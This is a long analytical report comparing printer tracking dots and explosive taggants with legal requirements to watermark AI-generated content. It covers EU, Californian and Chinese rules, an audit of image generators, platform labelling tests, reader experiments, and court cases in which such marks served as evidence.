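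His concern was justified. When the Leipzig group tried deda on its Canon printer, the main program found no dots, although they were visible after simple image processing. It then reported that it had anonymized the document, but the file was unchanged and the code was still readable. Escher told the group that the researchers had too few Canon samples and that Canon's patterns are harder to detect. One failure on one model is little evidence about other brands, but it shows that trusting such a tool's success message can be risky.

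### Tests by forensic examiners

Ahmad Salim, then in the forgery department of Egypt's forensic authority, examined Ricoh printers with Asmaa Abdalla. They collected 400 colour printouts from 93 machines of 15 models in Egyptian printing offices between 2014 and 2018, and scanned them at high resolution. Every printout had a pattern of seven columns and eight rows, repeated 12 times across the page and 18 times down it, for a total of 216 copies per sheet.

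Each machine had its own arrangement of dots, which did not change over days, months or years. Salim and Abdalla concluded that the Ricoh code records the serial number and model but no date or time. Unlike a DocuColor page, a Ricoh page therefore cannot be traced to a particular print job in an office. The Leipzig group likewise found that its Canon machine printed the same 18 dots regardless of the date.

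Salim and Abdalla, who had used the same technique on Xerox printouts in an earlier study, report 100 percent accuracy. The result is good evidence that the code is present on these models and stays constant. It is weaker evidence of how well examiners would do in real cases, because the researchers describe no blind test and used fresh, complete pages from known machines. They also leave out the calculations that turn the dots into a serial number, so other laboratories cannot check that step.

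They wrote in 2019 that they did the work because no digital forensic laboratory in the world had a scientific method for identifying the colour laser printer behind a forgery. Yet police with access to BITMAP had been getting such identifications since the 1990s. The secrecy that kept the method from forgers evidently also kept it from some of the examiners who were supposed to catch them.

### Europol's service

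European police gradually centralised the tracing. *Tracking dots in printers* recounts that in 2000 Europol, the EU's police agency, reported work on a register of counterfeit money from "traceable colour copiers". By 2003 Europol had persuaded the Council of the European Union to fund a BITMAP intelligence centre, whose database was to hold decoded codes and investigative data, including personal data on companies and people connected with the cases.

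The document the Council approved described BITMAP as the identification of "offset processes" used, among other things, to counterfeit banknotes. This wording gave ministers little indication that BITMAP meant tracing office copiers. By 2009 Europol could decode the marks itself and was training national police forces. Ukraine and Turkey were among the countries that most often asked for its help, according to Czech police experts, and Russian police also received training.

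*Tracking dots in printers* also states that by 2007 Europol was handling more requests about documents than about forged euros. If so, a tool that governments had justified by the threat to banknotes would have been serving mainly another purpose within about 15 years. But the paper gives no totals, and the Europol reports it quotes, from 2000 and 2009, mention only counterfeit money and counterfeiters. The claim should count as unconfirmed without Europol's own figures for 2007.

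The word "documents" is also ambiguous. It could mean forged passports, residence permits and cheques, which are close to the original purpose, or it could include anonymous letters and leaked files. Only requests to trace such letters and leaks would support EFF's fear that governments would use the codes to find dissenters, so a breakdown by type of offence would be more informative than the total.

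### How much the codes help

Very little has been published about what printer codes have achieved. Cipherbrain's *News about the yellow dots on laser printouts*, a blog post by a writer on codes and ciphers, lists only four cases in which a printer code presumably helped to convict someone: those of an arsonist in Berlin, a militant Islamist, a sender of threatening letters and Winner. None involved counterfeit money. Police may well have used the codes in many counterfeiting cases without mentioning them, since publicity would have helped other counterfeiters, so four is not an estimate of the total.

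A fall in counterfeiting by copier would not show that tracking codes work either, because better banknotes or a second measure that central banks used at the same time could also explain it. Many copiers and image programs recognise a pattern on banknotes and will not copy the notes properly. This blocks the copy before a crime occurs and does not identify the user. The Leipzig group's Canon left parts of euro notes blank or covered them with streaks, but copied them normally when the group hid part of the pattern.

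A proper measure of how much printer codes help police would start with every request that Europol and the manufacturers received. It would then count how many pages had a readable code, how often the manufacturer could name a buyer, and how often this led police to a new suspect. Europol and the manufacturers are better placed to compile these numbers than anyone was for taggants, because every trace had to pass through one of a few offices.

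Investigators can also identify printers without codes. In *Features of laser printers in the context of identification studies*, Sadowska and Osemlak (2025) describe how their Polish police laboratory looks for marks left by worn rollers, scratched drums and dirty glass. They mention the codes only briefly. In one case, specks on the scanner glass, probably correction fluid, matched those on a disputed survey map closely enough for a definite identification. Such marks can appear on black-and-white pages, and a user has no obvious way to avoid leaving them.

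Dirt and scratches in a printer can leave marks that link a page to it, but cleaning removes the dirt and a repair can remove a scratch. Matching these marks also works best when the police already have the suspect's printer, whose memory may even contain the document. A tracking code lasts longer and can give the police a lead before they have found any printer. That lead depends on the manufacturer's sales records and is least useful when the serial number leads to a copy shop.

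## AI marking laws and how far firms comply

Printer codes spread through a quiet agreement within one industry. Governments are instead trying to require marks on AI output by law, and they have to reach far more firms than the few that made colour copiers. The EU requires companies that offer AI generators to mark their output, and since 2 December 2026 this duty has covered older systems as well as new ones. Social media platforms can still discard the marks, and readers learn of a hidden mark only if they check for it or a platform shows it to them.

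### What the EU requires

Under Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act, providers of AI systems that generate or alter audio, images, video or text must mark the output in a form that software can read. They must also give people who may come across the output a way to detect the mark. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), marking without a means of detection does not satisfy the law.

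A provider is anyone who develops a system, or has one developed, and offers it in the EU under their own name. An app maker that builds on another company's image model must therefore mark the app's pictures, even if it has no control over the model. Firms based elsewhere have the same duty if they offer their systems in the EU.

The mark only has to show that AI made or altered the content. It does not have to name the company, the tool or the user, and under the guidelines, providers should not process information about the content's creator for this purpose.

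The marking duty took effect on 2 August 2026, but the guidelines give systems already on the market until 2 December. The extra time comes from *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the AI Act in July. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, notes that the delay did not apply to the Act's other transparency duties. Jarovsky (2026) reported the end of the extra period on 2 December in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*. It is too early for a record of enforcement.

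The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, it is the lower of the two. A start-up with a turnover of €2 million could be fined at most €60,000, while a company with a turnover of €100 billion could be fined up to €3 billion. Anyone can lodge a complaint. National authorities enforce the rule for most systems, and the Commission's AI Office does so when the same company provides both the model and the system built on it.

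Article 50(4) covers visible labels. It applies to deployers, meaning the businesses, public bodies and professionals who use an AI system. They must disclose deepfakes, which the Act defines as AI-generated or AI-altered images, audio or video that resemble real people, places or events and would falsely seem authentic. They must also disclose AI-written text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless someone has reviewed it and a person or company takes editorial responsibility for it.

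### What the EU duty leaves out

The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. Still, the guidelines are the best indication of how regulators will apply it. The European Commission (2026) approved their content on 20 July and postponed formal adoption until the translations were ready.

Several exemptions follow the technical limits of watermarks. Providers need not mark source code, captions, single words or other very short output. They also need not mark messages between machines or technical documents that stay inside a company. Exempting code is sensible because the watermark performed badly on it in tests, but it means the law doesn't cover one of the most common uses of AI.

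Editing is harder to classify. The guidelines exempt correcting grammar, removing noise, blurring faces, converting a black-and-white picture to colour, and AI translation. They require a mark on summaries, on paraphrases that change the style and meaning, and on photographs from which AI has removed a person if this changes the meaning. By this reading, Claude's watermark on translated text goes further than the law requires. A firm cannot always tell in advance whether the output of a request will need a mark, so marking everything may be simpler.

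Article 50 has no general exemption for free and open-source systems, so a developer who offers an open-weight image model through a website has to mark its pictures. A developer who publishes only the model does not, because the Act's marking duty applies to systems, which include an interface and other components. The guidelines only encourage model developers to build in marks. Someone who downloads such a model and runs it privately may therefore produce unmarked pictures without anyone breaking the marking rule.

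Private individuals are also exempt from the duty to add visible labels. The guidelines give the example of a person who makes a deepfake in a personal capacity and posts it on social media. The company that provides the tool must still put a hidden mark in the file, but the person who posts the picture does not have to say it is synthetic. Other users then depend on the platform to tell them.

The AI Act does not require platforms that only distribute other people's content to preserve or read marks, because they are neither providers nor deployers. The guidelines "strongly" encourage them to preserve marks. Under the Digital Services Act, very large platforms must also reduce systemic risks such as disinformation. Reading marks is one way to do so, but this duty is much looser than a rule against deleting them.

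### The code of practice

Six independent experts wrote the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026), which the Commission published on 10 June. Signing is voluntary. Firms that sign can use the code to show that they comply with the law, and regulators will focus on whether they have kept their commitments. Other firms must explain how else they comply and can expect more requests for information.

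Images, audio, video and text in files such as PDFs generally need two marks under the code: digitally signed metadata that records whether the content is AI-generated or altered, and a watermark that people cannot perceive. IPTC (2026), which maintains the main standard for photo metadata, interprets the code's references to richer metadata standards as including C2PA. Plain text, such as a chatbot's answer, has nowhere to keep metadata, so it needs only the watermark, and only above 200 tokens. The code's drafters chose that threshold because it is the shortest length at which current methods have even basic reliability, and they expect it to fall.

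When users upload files for editing, signatories must keep any metadata they recognise. They must also forbid people from removing the metadata, although developers of open-source systems only have to warn against this in the documentation. Naming the AI system and its maker in the metadata is optional.

The code requires detectors to be free in nearly all cases. Providers with fewer than a million monthly users can charge a person who makes a large number of requests, but only if the detector is expensive to run. They can never charge regulators, police, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers or civil-society groups. Companies must give the public access to the detector for any content the public may see, but they can restrict detectors for plain text to verified experts.

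That restriction is reasonable because text watermarks are weak, but it limits what the law achieves. A teacher may qualify through a school, but a parent, a landlord or someone judging an anonymous review probably does not. For now, the text watermark will mostly serve professionals, as the printer code did.

When a company replaces its detector, the new one must read the old marks as well as the new ones. A company that shuts down without a replacement must give its detector to the authorities. EU explosives law similarly requires manufacturers to keep package records even after they go out of business.

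The code is much less exact about accuracy. Signatories must demonstrate "low error rates" and high reliability, but the code sets no maximum for false positives and no minimum for detection. They must test the effects of everyday changes such as compression, cropping, screenshots, paraphrase, and printing followed by scanning, and also consider deliberate attacks. Until regulators recognise common benchmarks, companies may use their own. Two companies could therefore both report detecting 95 percent of marked pictures, even if one wrongly flags ten times as many genuine pictures as the other.

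*Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (2025) warned of this a year before the code appeared. It argues that without shared tests, nobody can verify compliance, and a firm can use a weak watermark and still claim to comply. The Swiss explosives laboratory avoids both problems because it applies a fixed threshold, ten taggants recovered from a standard test blast, and does the test itself. The code's drafters had a fair reason to put off setting a threshold, since short texts could not meet one that suits photographs. But they could have set a separate threshold for each medium, at least for images, where the best published results are already strong.

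Signatories to the code have until 2 February 2027 to make their watermark detectors work together. They can adopt a common way to send queries to the right detector, build a shared detector, or add a "signpost", an openly readable mark that shows which company's detector to use. With a signpost, users would not have to try one detector after another, but anyone trying to remove the watermark could read it too. The AI Office will review the code at least every two years, according to the European Commission.

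The code offers a free icon built around the letters "AI" for visible labels. Signatories can use their own label if it has the same main element and is visible without clicking. Audio deepfakes need a short spoken notice at the start, or a distinctive sound that the company has taught listeners to recognise.

### Who has signed

By 18 November 2026, the European Commission (2026) listed 266 signatories, up from about 190 at the end of July. Of these, 103 had signed the provider section and 219 the deployer section, so 56 had signed both. The provider list includes Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Black Forest Labs, whose open-weight image models many other services use.

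Adobe, Amazon, ByteDance, Midjourney, Stability AI and xAI are not on the list of signatories, so they have made no public commitment to the code's two marks and free detectors. They can still comply with the law in other ways, and Adobe has long supported C2PA. The number of signatories is a poor measure of how much AI output the code covers, because many are small consultancies, publishers or advertising agencies, and one large chatbot company can produce more text than all of these combined.

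### California, China, India and South Korea

California's AI Transparency Act, amended in October 2025, has applied since 2 August 2026. It covers image, video and audio generators with more than a million monthly users, but not text generators. Providers must include a hidden mark that carries more information than the EU's, and must also offer users a visible label.

China's labelling measures took effect on 1 September 2025. They require visible labels on content that could confuse the public and hidden labels in the metadata, and they set specific duties for platforms.

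| | EU | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must mark | Providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text | Providers of large image, video and audio generators | AI service providers; platforms add labels too |
| What the hidden mark says | AI made or altered this | Provider, system and version, time, and a unique identifier | AI-generated, provider's name or code, and a content number |
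| Who can read it | The public, but perhaps only experts for plain text | The public, through the provider's free detector | Mainly platforms, which then show a label |
| Main exemptions | Code, short text, minor editing, models without a system | Text, small providers, some games and films | No visible label if the user asks and accepts responsibility, with logs kept for six months |
| Penalty | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | $5,000 per violation per day | Penalties under other laws |

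Chinese platforms must check the metadata of what users post. If a platform finds a hidden AI label, it must tell viewers that the content is AI-generated. If it finds none, it must label the content as possibly AI-generated when the user declares that AI made it, and as suspected of being AI-generated when the platform's own analysis finds traces of AI. Viewers can therefore see roughly how strong the evidence is.

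From 1 January 2027, California will require platforms with more than two million monthly users to look for provenance data that follows a widely adopted standard, show users what it contains, and not knowingly strip it. From the same date, websites that host AI systems for download may not knowingly offer ones that fail to add the required marks. This rule covers some of the open-weight systems that are hardest for regulators to reach, though people can still share the files directly. Requirements for camera makers begin in 2028.

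India amended its internet rules in February 2026 to require prominent labels and, where feasible, permanent metadata on synthetic content. Large social media platforms must ask users whether AI made what they upload and check the answer. A platform that knowingly tolerates violations can lose its protection from liability for users' posts. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, requires providers to disclose when output is made by generative AI. Violations can bring fines of up to 30 million won, but the government promised not to impose any for at least the first year.

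### An audit of fifty image generators

Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig examined 50 image generators before the EU duty applied, in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (2025), later published as *Missing the Mark* (2026). They chose ten companies that use their own models, 30 apps and websites from the top results in Google and Apple's App Store, and ten systems on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

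The researchers made at least two pictures with each system. One prompt was "A PhD student", and the other asked for a deepfake of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. If a service refused the second, they asked for a fake photograph of a flood in Maastricht. They then searched the files for AI-related metadata, C2PA records and the two kinds of watermark they had a detector for, and looked for visible labels. They also read each service's documentation and any public code.

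| Kind of service | Tested | Hidden mark | Visible label always on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies using their own model | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Apps and websites using another company's named model | 15 | 6 | 1 |
| Systems on Hugging Face | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Apps and websites that do not name the model | 15 | 3 | 1 |
| All | 50 | 19 | 4 |

Only 19 of the 50 systems (38 percent) used any hidden mark, and five of those marked only some of their pictures. Twelve systems used metadata and eight used watermarks. Only Gemini used both, and its metadata was not among the five C2PA records the researchers found. So none of the 50 detectably combined C2PA metadata with a watermark, which is the obvious way to provide the two marks in the later code.

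Visible labels were rarer. Four services always added one, and five others made it optional or added it only in the free version, so some companies in effect charged customers to remove it. None of the nine reserved the label for deepfakes, probably because labelling everything is simpler than deciding which pictures could deceive someone.

The study's figure of 38 percent is a lower limit on the share of services that mark their pictures, because some companies may have used watermarks that the researchers had no way to detect. Some apps also forced the researchers to save pictures in an unusual way, which may have removed metadata. The share of pictures that carry marks may have been well above 38 percent, since ChatGPT and Gemini both had marks and produce far more pictures than an obscure phone app.

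Output often went unmarked when one company built a service on another's model. Stability AI and Black Forest Labs published watermarking tools with some of their models, but Rijsbosch and colleagues could not find the watermark in many of the services built on them. OpenAI's own app added C2PA records, but other apps using its models did not automatically include them. Suppliers that run their models on their own servers could mark all the output there, but some evidently added the mark only in their own apps.

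The researchers therefore wanted the marking duty to fall on the few companies that make advanced image models, possibly by treating a ready-to-use connection to a model as a system in its own right. This would have made enforcement easier. The Commission's guidelines instead exclude models from the duty and let app makers rely on a model supplier's mark if it is good enough.

Marking laws will be hardest to enforce against companies that do not use their own models. Their services were the least likely to be marked, and only 11 of the 40 had a hidden mark. Most app and website providers in the study were outside the EU (three of 40 were in the EU according to the text, four according to the table). A national regulator can fine a small app maker abroad but may struggle to collect the money, and the maker can reappear under another name. Regulators may do better to work through app stores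 and model suppliers.

Repeating this test would be the obvious way to measure the law's effect, because Rijsbosch and colleagues published their software. A repeat would need better access to companies' detectors, which the code now promises to researchers. Text is harder to audit, as Desyatirikov showed this year by trying to find Claude's watermark without the key and getting an inconclusive result. The provider list also suggests where to look first, since only OpenAI and Google, of the ten companies in the study with their own models, had signed the code by November.

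### Whether platforms keep and show the marks

Journalists have tested the platforms more directly than regulators have. In October 2025 The Washington Post uploaded a video made with OpenAI's Sora, with its C2PA record, to eight social media platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was not real, and it did so in the description rather than on the video. One video is not enough to estimate a failure rate, but the platforms could not blame a missing mark, because the video had one when it was uploaded.

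In a larger audit the same month, Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, posted 516 AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled about 30 percent of them. Google and Meta failed to label some content made with their own tools, even though each controlled both the mark and the platform. This suggests that labelling fails within companies as well as between them.

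Both tests measure the outcome that matters to readers, but they came before the EU duty began, and practice has since changed. Constantin (2026), in *AI labels become compulsory on authentic-looking content under EU rules*, mentions that YouTube has begun to label AI videos automatically, whether or not the uploader discloses them. But a platform that labels only what its own classifier recognises still ignores signed records that would give it a more certain answer.

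Platforms have some reasons to strip metadata, because it takes up space and can reveal where someone took a photograph. They could still store the fact that AI made a picture and delete the rest. Rijsbosch and colleagues point out that large platforms also have their own interest in recognising synthetic pictures, because they want to keep such pictures out of the training data for new models.

### What a label does to readers

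A visible label can change what people believe without helping them tell true from false. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports two online experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. Labelling a headline as AI-generated made people rate it as less accurate and less worth sharing. The effect was about the same whether the headline was true or false, and whether a person or AI wrote it. It was a third as large as the effect of labelling a headline "false".

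The readers reacted as they did partly because they tended to assume, wrongly, that AI had written the whole article without human supervision. A label that distinguishes "generated" from "modified" may reduce this misunderstanding, and the EU code encourages companies to make that distinction. According to the code, the label is meant to inform people about a deepfake's origin, not its trustworthiness, but these experiments suggest that many readers will take it as a comment on both.

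Labels may also reduce persuasion less than expected. Gallegos and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument about a public policy. Some read that an expert AI had written it, some that a human expert had, and some saw no label. Nearly everyone who saw a label believed it, but the labels made no significant difference to how far the arguments moved opinions, which was almost ten percentage points on average. This is not surprising, because an argument can be sound whoever wrote it, whereas a photograph's value as evidence depends on a camera having been there.

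The best-known experiment on unlabelled content tested fact-check warnings rather than AI labels. In *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), Pennycook and colleagues showed more than 5,000 people a mix of true and false headlines. When some false headlines had a warning, people rated the other false headlines as more accurate than a control group did. They seem to have assumed that someone had checked those headlines and found nothing wrong.

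The same could happen with AI labels, though an "AI" icon is a weaker signal than a warning that a story is false, and the effect may be smaller for pictures. In the experiment, adding a "verified" sign to some true headlines removed the problem because readers no longer took a missing label as a sign of approval. Signed camera records could serve as the "verified" sign for photographs. But EFF points out that most cameras will never produce such records and that most images online will have neither a watermark nor provenance metadata. Readers would therefore have to learn that no label means "unknown", which is harder to teach than the meaning of either label.

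Most people never see hidden marks, so the marks avoid some of these effects but also inform hardly anyone. The Act requires providers to give people the information by the time of their "first exposure". For hidden marks, the guidelines take this to mean when someone decides to verify the content and opens the detector. People who already doubt a picture can check it, but those who find it convincing, whom a deepfake is meant to fool, have no reason to.

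The code counts a detector as effective if people can access and understand its results, and it requires a "user-based assessment" of this. But it sets no minimum score and leaves studies with test panels optional. Such studies are cheap compared with building a watermark, so their cost is a weak reason to leave them optional.

### Why printers were easier

The copier industry was small enough to act through one trade association, and police used one program to read its codes. A printed page also reached its holder without passing through a website that might remove the dots, and the investigator who read them had a reason to look for them.

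Marks on AI output can fail in three ways that printer codes largely avoided. The generator may not add a mark, as with most of the small apps in the 2025 audit and with open-weight models that people run themselves. The platform may strip the mark or ignore it. The reader may overlook or misunderstand the label, or never open the detector.

Better marking by generators cannot make up for platforms that don't show labels and viewers who don't notice them. Suppose that 80 percent of synthetic pictures have a mark, that platforms show a label for half of those, and that half of viewers notice the label. Viewers would then get the information the law intends in only 20 percent of viewings (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.2). If generators marked every picture, that figure would rise to only 25 percent. If platforms instead showed a label for every marked picture, it would double to 40 percent.

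The numbers are invented, but tests from 2025 suggest that platforms were at least as weak a point as the large generators. Big platforms are also far fewer than AI apps, so they are the closest equivalent to the handful of copier manufacturers. China already requires platforms to act on the marks, and California will from January 2027. The EU has so far relied mainly on encouragement.

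## Cases in which a mark was evidence

Taggants and printer codes were meant to produce evidence against particular offenders, and police have used both in criminal cases. In the best-documented cases, police also had other strong evidence, so it is hard to tell what the mark added. The clearest examples for AI marks so far come from journalists checking pictures and videos, and some of those checks went wrong.

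### The truck bomb in Maryland

At about 10 p.m. on 10 May 1979, Nathan Allen and a friend got into Allen's truck to go home from work. When Allen turned on the lights or the ignition, a bomb exploded, killing him and injuring his friend. A jury convicted James McFillin, a neighbour and relative of Allen's. The Fourth Circuit upheld the conviction in *United States of America v. James L. McFillin* (1981), which sets out the evidence.

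The bomber happened to use an explosive from ATF's pilot programme. ATF collected taggants from around the truck, and all but one of those it analysed indicated Tovex 220 that DuPont had made in Martinsburg, West Virginia, on 2 December 1978. Lawrence Jenkins, a registered dealer in the same town, had received some of that batch and sold two sticks of it on 10 March 1979 to McFillin, who bought them in his own name.

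In this case investigators traced the mark all the way to a person, but the prosecution had plenty of other evidence. McFillin believed that his wife was in love with Allen, and she had told him she would leave when the school year ended. Two days before the bombing, he told a neighbour's son that he would like to blow up Allen's house. He argued with Allen on the morning of the bombing and left home that afternoon for long enough to plant or activate a bomb. When he came back, he insisted that his brother leave with him at once for West Virginia. Investigators with a warrant searched the boot of his car and found wires that matched pieces from the scene, and a notebook in his handwriting listing Allen's shifts.

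The judges did not explain whether the taggants led ATF to McFillin or whether he was already a suspect, and they did not describe the grounds for the search warrant. If the trace to Jenkins helped agents get the warrant, the taggants helped them find the wires and the notebook. But the threat and the family quarrel may have been enough for a warrant, in which case the taggants only strengthened a case that police would have built anyway.

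The taggants' weight at trial is also uncertain. McFillin seems to have admitted the purchase in March, because he later bought more explosives and passed them off to ATF agents as the sticks from Jenkins. The taggants also showed that the bomb came from the same batch as the sticks from Jenkins. That match proves less the more common the batch was among local buyers. If the batch made up a tenth of the Tovex on sale in the area, an innocent buyer would have had about a one-in-ten chance of owning matching sticks. The decision doesn't give the batch's share of local sales.

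The Office of Technology Assessment reported that the case's investigators and prosecutors considered the taggant evidence very helpful. Eighteen years later, the National Research Council wrote that its importance in securing the conviction was "still being debated". Both accounts can be right, since evidence can help a prosecutor without being necessary for a conviction. ATF's investigators also had an interest in the success of a programme their agency sponsored.

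Unmarked parts of a bomb can provide similar evidence, as the wires did here. The National Research Council's report on gunpowders describes the bomb at the 1996 Atlanta Olympics, which contained about six pounds of masonry nails. The type and quantity were unusual, and the FBI asked anyone who knew of such a purchase to come forward. The Council therefore judged taggants by what they would add to the other physical evidence.

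In later accounts of the Maryland case, the National Research Council misspelled the defendant's name as "McFillen", and the appeal judges dated the conviction to 19 December 1980. The trial judge gave the date as 17 December 1979 in *United States v. McFillin* (District Court of Maryland, 1980). The trial judge's date must be right, because that opinion was issued in April 1980, before the date the appeal judges gave. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in November 1981, according to Leagle.

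### Copied banknotes and forged tickets

The earliest published case of a printer code used as evidence may be from Hong Kong. *The Identification of Colour Photocopiers* (Li and Leung, 1998) describes photocopied $500 notes that the authorities seized in a secret workshop. The examiners found a pattern of dots on the copies and used it to identify the Rank Xerox colour copier that had produced them. They then surveyed Canon and Ricoh copiers. Copies from the more expensive Canon models also had dots, which the examiners thought were probably identification marks.

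Li and Leung published this six years before the codes became widely known. They presented the dots as a discovery, which suggests that nobody had told them about the code.

In a second case, physical evidence supported the code. *Forensic Evidence Relative to Canon Full-Colour Photocopies* (Shell, 1999) describes bundles of counterfeit Canadian $5 and $20 notes found at a residence. Investigators already suspected a particular Canon CLC550 copier, and the code confirmed their suspicion by linking the copier to the notes. Permanent images on its transfer drum, the part that carries the picture to the paper, confirmed that it had copied a banknote. Because the two kinds of evidence were independent and agreed, the code is unlikely to have been misread.

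Dutch railway police used the dots at an earlier stage of an investigation. According to Anzuoni's *Tracing Paper*, anonymous police sources told a journalist in 2004 that they were using the dots to identify members of a gang that printed counterfeit train tickets. This is closer to what supporters of tracing marks hope for, a lead to people the police cannot yet name. Anzuoni does not report whether the dots led to a conviction.

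An older case shows how hard it is to trace a document to a copier without a serial number. In 1971, activists broke into an FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, and sent copies of its files to newspapers. According to Anzuoni, Xerox helped the FBI establish that the copies came from a Xerox 660 and supplied a list of customers who leased that model, but then refused further help. The FBI assigned more than 200 agents to the case but never prosecuted anyone for the burglary. A serial number on each page could have narrowed the search to one machine, though the FBI would still have needed to find out who had used it.

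### Reality Winner

The leaked National Security Agency report that The Intercept published in June 2017 is the most famous document with printer dots. Reality Winner, a contractor in Georgia, had printed it and mailed it to the outlet. Errata Security's *How The Intercept Outed Reality Winner* (2017) encouraged the belief that the dots identified her, but the FBI described finding her a different way.

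FBI agent Garrick wrote in *Affidavit in Support of Application for Arrest Warrant* (2017) that the news outlet contacted the agency on 30 May and gave it a copy of the report. The agency noticed creases in the pages, which suggested that someone had printed them and carried them out. It audited access to the report and found that six people had printed it. It checked their desk computers and found that only Winner had been in email contact with the outlet. On 3 June she admitted to Garrick that she had printed the report, taken it out of the office and posted it.

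Garrick did not mention printer dots. The table sets his account beside what the dots could have shown.

| Question | Garrick's account | What the dots could have shown |
|---|---|---|
| Had someone printed the report? | Yes, because the pages had creases | Yes, on a colour laser printer |
| When? | About 9 May, with no method given | 9 May, 6:20 |
| Who had printed it? | Six people, according to the audit | Only the printer's serial number |
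| Which of the six had leaked it? | Winner, the only one with email contact | Possibly one print job, if the logs recorded the times |
| What confirmed it? | Her admission | Nothing further |

If the email check had found nothing, investigators could have compared the time and printer serial number encoded in the dots with the print logs, which might have singled out one of the six people.

Winner's emails with The Intercept showed that she followed the outlet, but not that she had sent it anything. BuzzFeed News' *A Federal Government Contractor Has Been Charged With Leaking To The Intercept* describes them as a request for a podcast transcript and a reply confirming it. Another of the six could have contacted the outlet from a private phone. According to a timeline by the blog emptywheel, investigators also had a clue that someone had sent the document from Augusta, where Winner lived.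 This and the emails gave the FBI good reason to question her, and her admission confirmed that she was the source.

Investigators may still have read the dots. Anzuoni states that the scans sent to the agency included them, and that security experts thought the dots had helped to identify Winner or at least supported the other evidence. Garrick wrote that his affidavit did not contain everything he knew, so its failure to mention the dots does not prove that nobody used them. But his account does not depend on them. Fortune concluded much the same at the time, calling the traces on work computers a far bigger giveaway.

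Winner pleaded guilty, so no trial tested the question. She was sentenced to five years and three months, according to the Department of Justice's *Federal Government Contractor Sentenced for Removing and Transmitting Classified Materials*. The Cipherbrain blog includes her conviction in a short list of those that printer codes presumably helped to secure, but the affidavit does not support that.

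### AI marks in newsrooms

Journalists usually want to know whether a picture is real rather than who made it, and a watermark can quickly help them find out. If a reliable detector finds Google's mark in a supposed news photograph, Google's AI generated or altered at least part of it. A fact-checker can report this without knowing who made the picture.

Such a check can mislead. Gemini gave conflicting answers about the doctored White House photograph, and even the answer that the image contained signs of Google's AI would not have shown which part someone had changed. An unaltered copy would be much better evidence, because readers could compare the two.

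Lead Stories found that an earlier upload in the same chat can also cause errors in Gemini's answers, so fact-checkers should check each file in a new chat, record the result and repeat the check. A dedicated detector that reports its score directly would be safer than a chatbot that paraphrases it.

Signed metadata can mislead in the opposite direction, by making a fake image look authentic. Adam Horshack got a Nikon camera to sign an AI-generated image, which anyone relying on the signature would have taken for a camera original. A record can also stop passing validation, as the Arizona image's did within a year. Trials often take place a year or more after the events, so a lawyer who relies on such a record should save the full validation result and the software version when first checking the file.

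### Why the cases give no success rate

These cases prove that a taggant can survive a real bombing and match a named buyer's purchase, and that a printer code can link a forged note to a copier. The cases do not show how often this happens, because people seldom write up investigations in which they found no mark or the mark didn't help.

ATF's pilot was so small that few bombings could have involved tagged explosives. The Maryland conviction is encouraging given so few opportunities, but one case can't show whether taggants would help in most such bombings or in very few.

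Lists of successes may also include cases such as Winner's, where the code was present but may not have been needed. Switzerland's count of about 15 prosecutions with taggant evidence is more informative than any single case, but it does not show how the taggant affected each prosecution.

### Taggants in court

A mark can help police find a suspect even if no court would admit it as evidence. To help convict someone, it must also satisfy the rules on expert testimony. The *Frye* test, from a 1923 case, required a new scientific technique to be generally accepted in its field. McFillin argued that taggants failed this test because the explosives industry did not recognise them as a reliable way to trace explosives.

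Two ATF experts testified at the trial, a forensic chemist and Gerald Fuller, the manager of the taggant programme. Fuller said that searchers had recovered taggants in all but one of more than 300 test explosions, and that the exception was an improperly conducted test. His count presumably excluded the Ohio trials, in which most searches had found nothing. He also explained that one chip from the truck might not match the rest because a little of each batch stays in the factory's machinery and gets into the next. Analysts therefore use statistics to decide which batch the explosive came from.

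The appeal judges held that the *Frye* test did not apply, because taggants involved no new science. They considered it commonplace that small coloured particles could be mixed into a thick substance, survive an explosion, and be recovered and read. They contrasted this with the polygraph, which depends on assumptions about how people behave when they lie. They also noted that the dealer's sale to McFillin supported the taggant evidence, and they rejected McFillin's constitutional arguments.

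Calnan and Taslitz, two law professors on the National Research Council's committee, later took a stricter view. In *An Analysis of the Legal Issues* (1998), they argued that under *Frye*, properly understood, experts had to accept both the scientific principle and the technique that applied it. With DNA, for example, experts must accept both that nearly everyone's DNA is unique and that the laboratory's method can match two samples correctly. By this standard, the appeal judges relied too heavily on the simplicity of the principle. Nobody doubts that a coloured chip can survive a blast, but a jury also needs to know how often the whole procedure identifies the wrong batch.

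Calnan and Taslitz also wrote that courts should define the relevant field to limit bias. Their example was voice identification, a now-discredited technique whose inventors and regular users had an interest in its acceptance. The same concern applies to the Maryland trial, where both experts worked for the agency that sponsored the taggant.

In 1993 the Supreme Court replaced *Frye* in federal courts with the *Daubert* test, which asks judges to consider several questions:

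- Has anyone tested the theory and the technique in ways that could have proved them wrong?
- Have other experts reviewed them, and have the results been published?
- What is the known or potential error rate?
- Do standards govern how examiners use the technique?
- Is it widely accepted?

A technique doesn't have to pass on every point, because the judge weighs the answers together. Calnan and Taslitz still thought that *Daubert* should keep most of the taggants proposed in the 1990s out of criminal trials until researchers had tested them further. The National Research Council concluded more cautiously in its main report that most "may be inadmissible". It agreed with them that the underlying science was largely sound, but found that the techniques hadn't been tested, reviewed or standardised enough.

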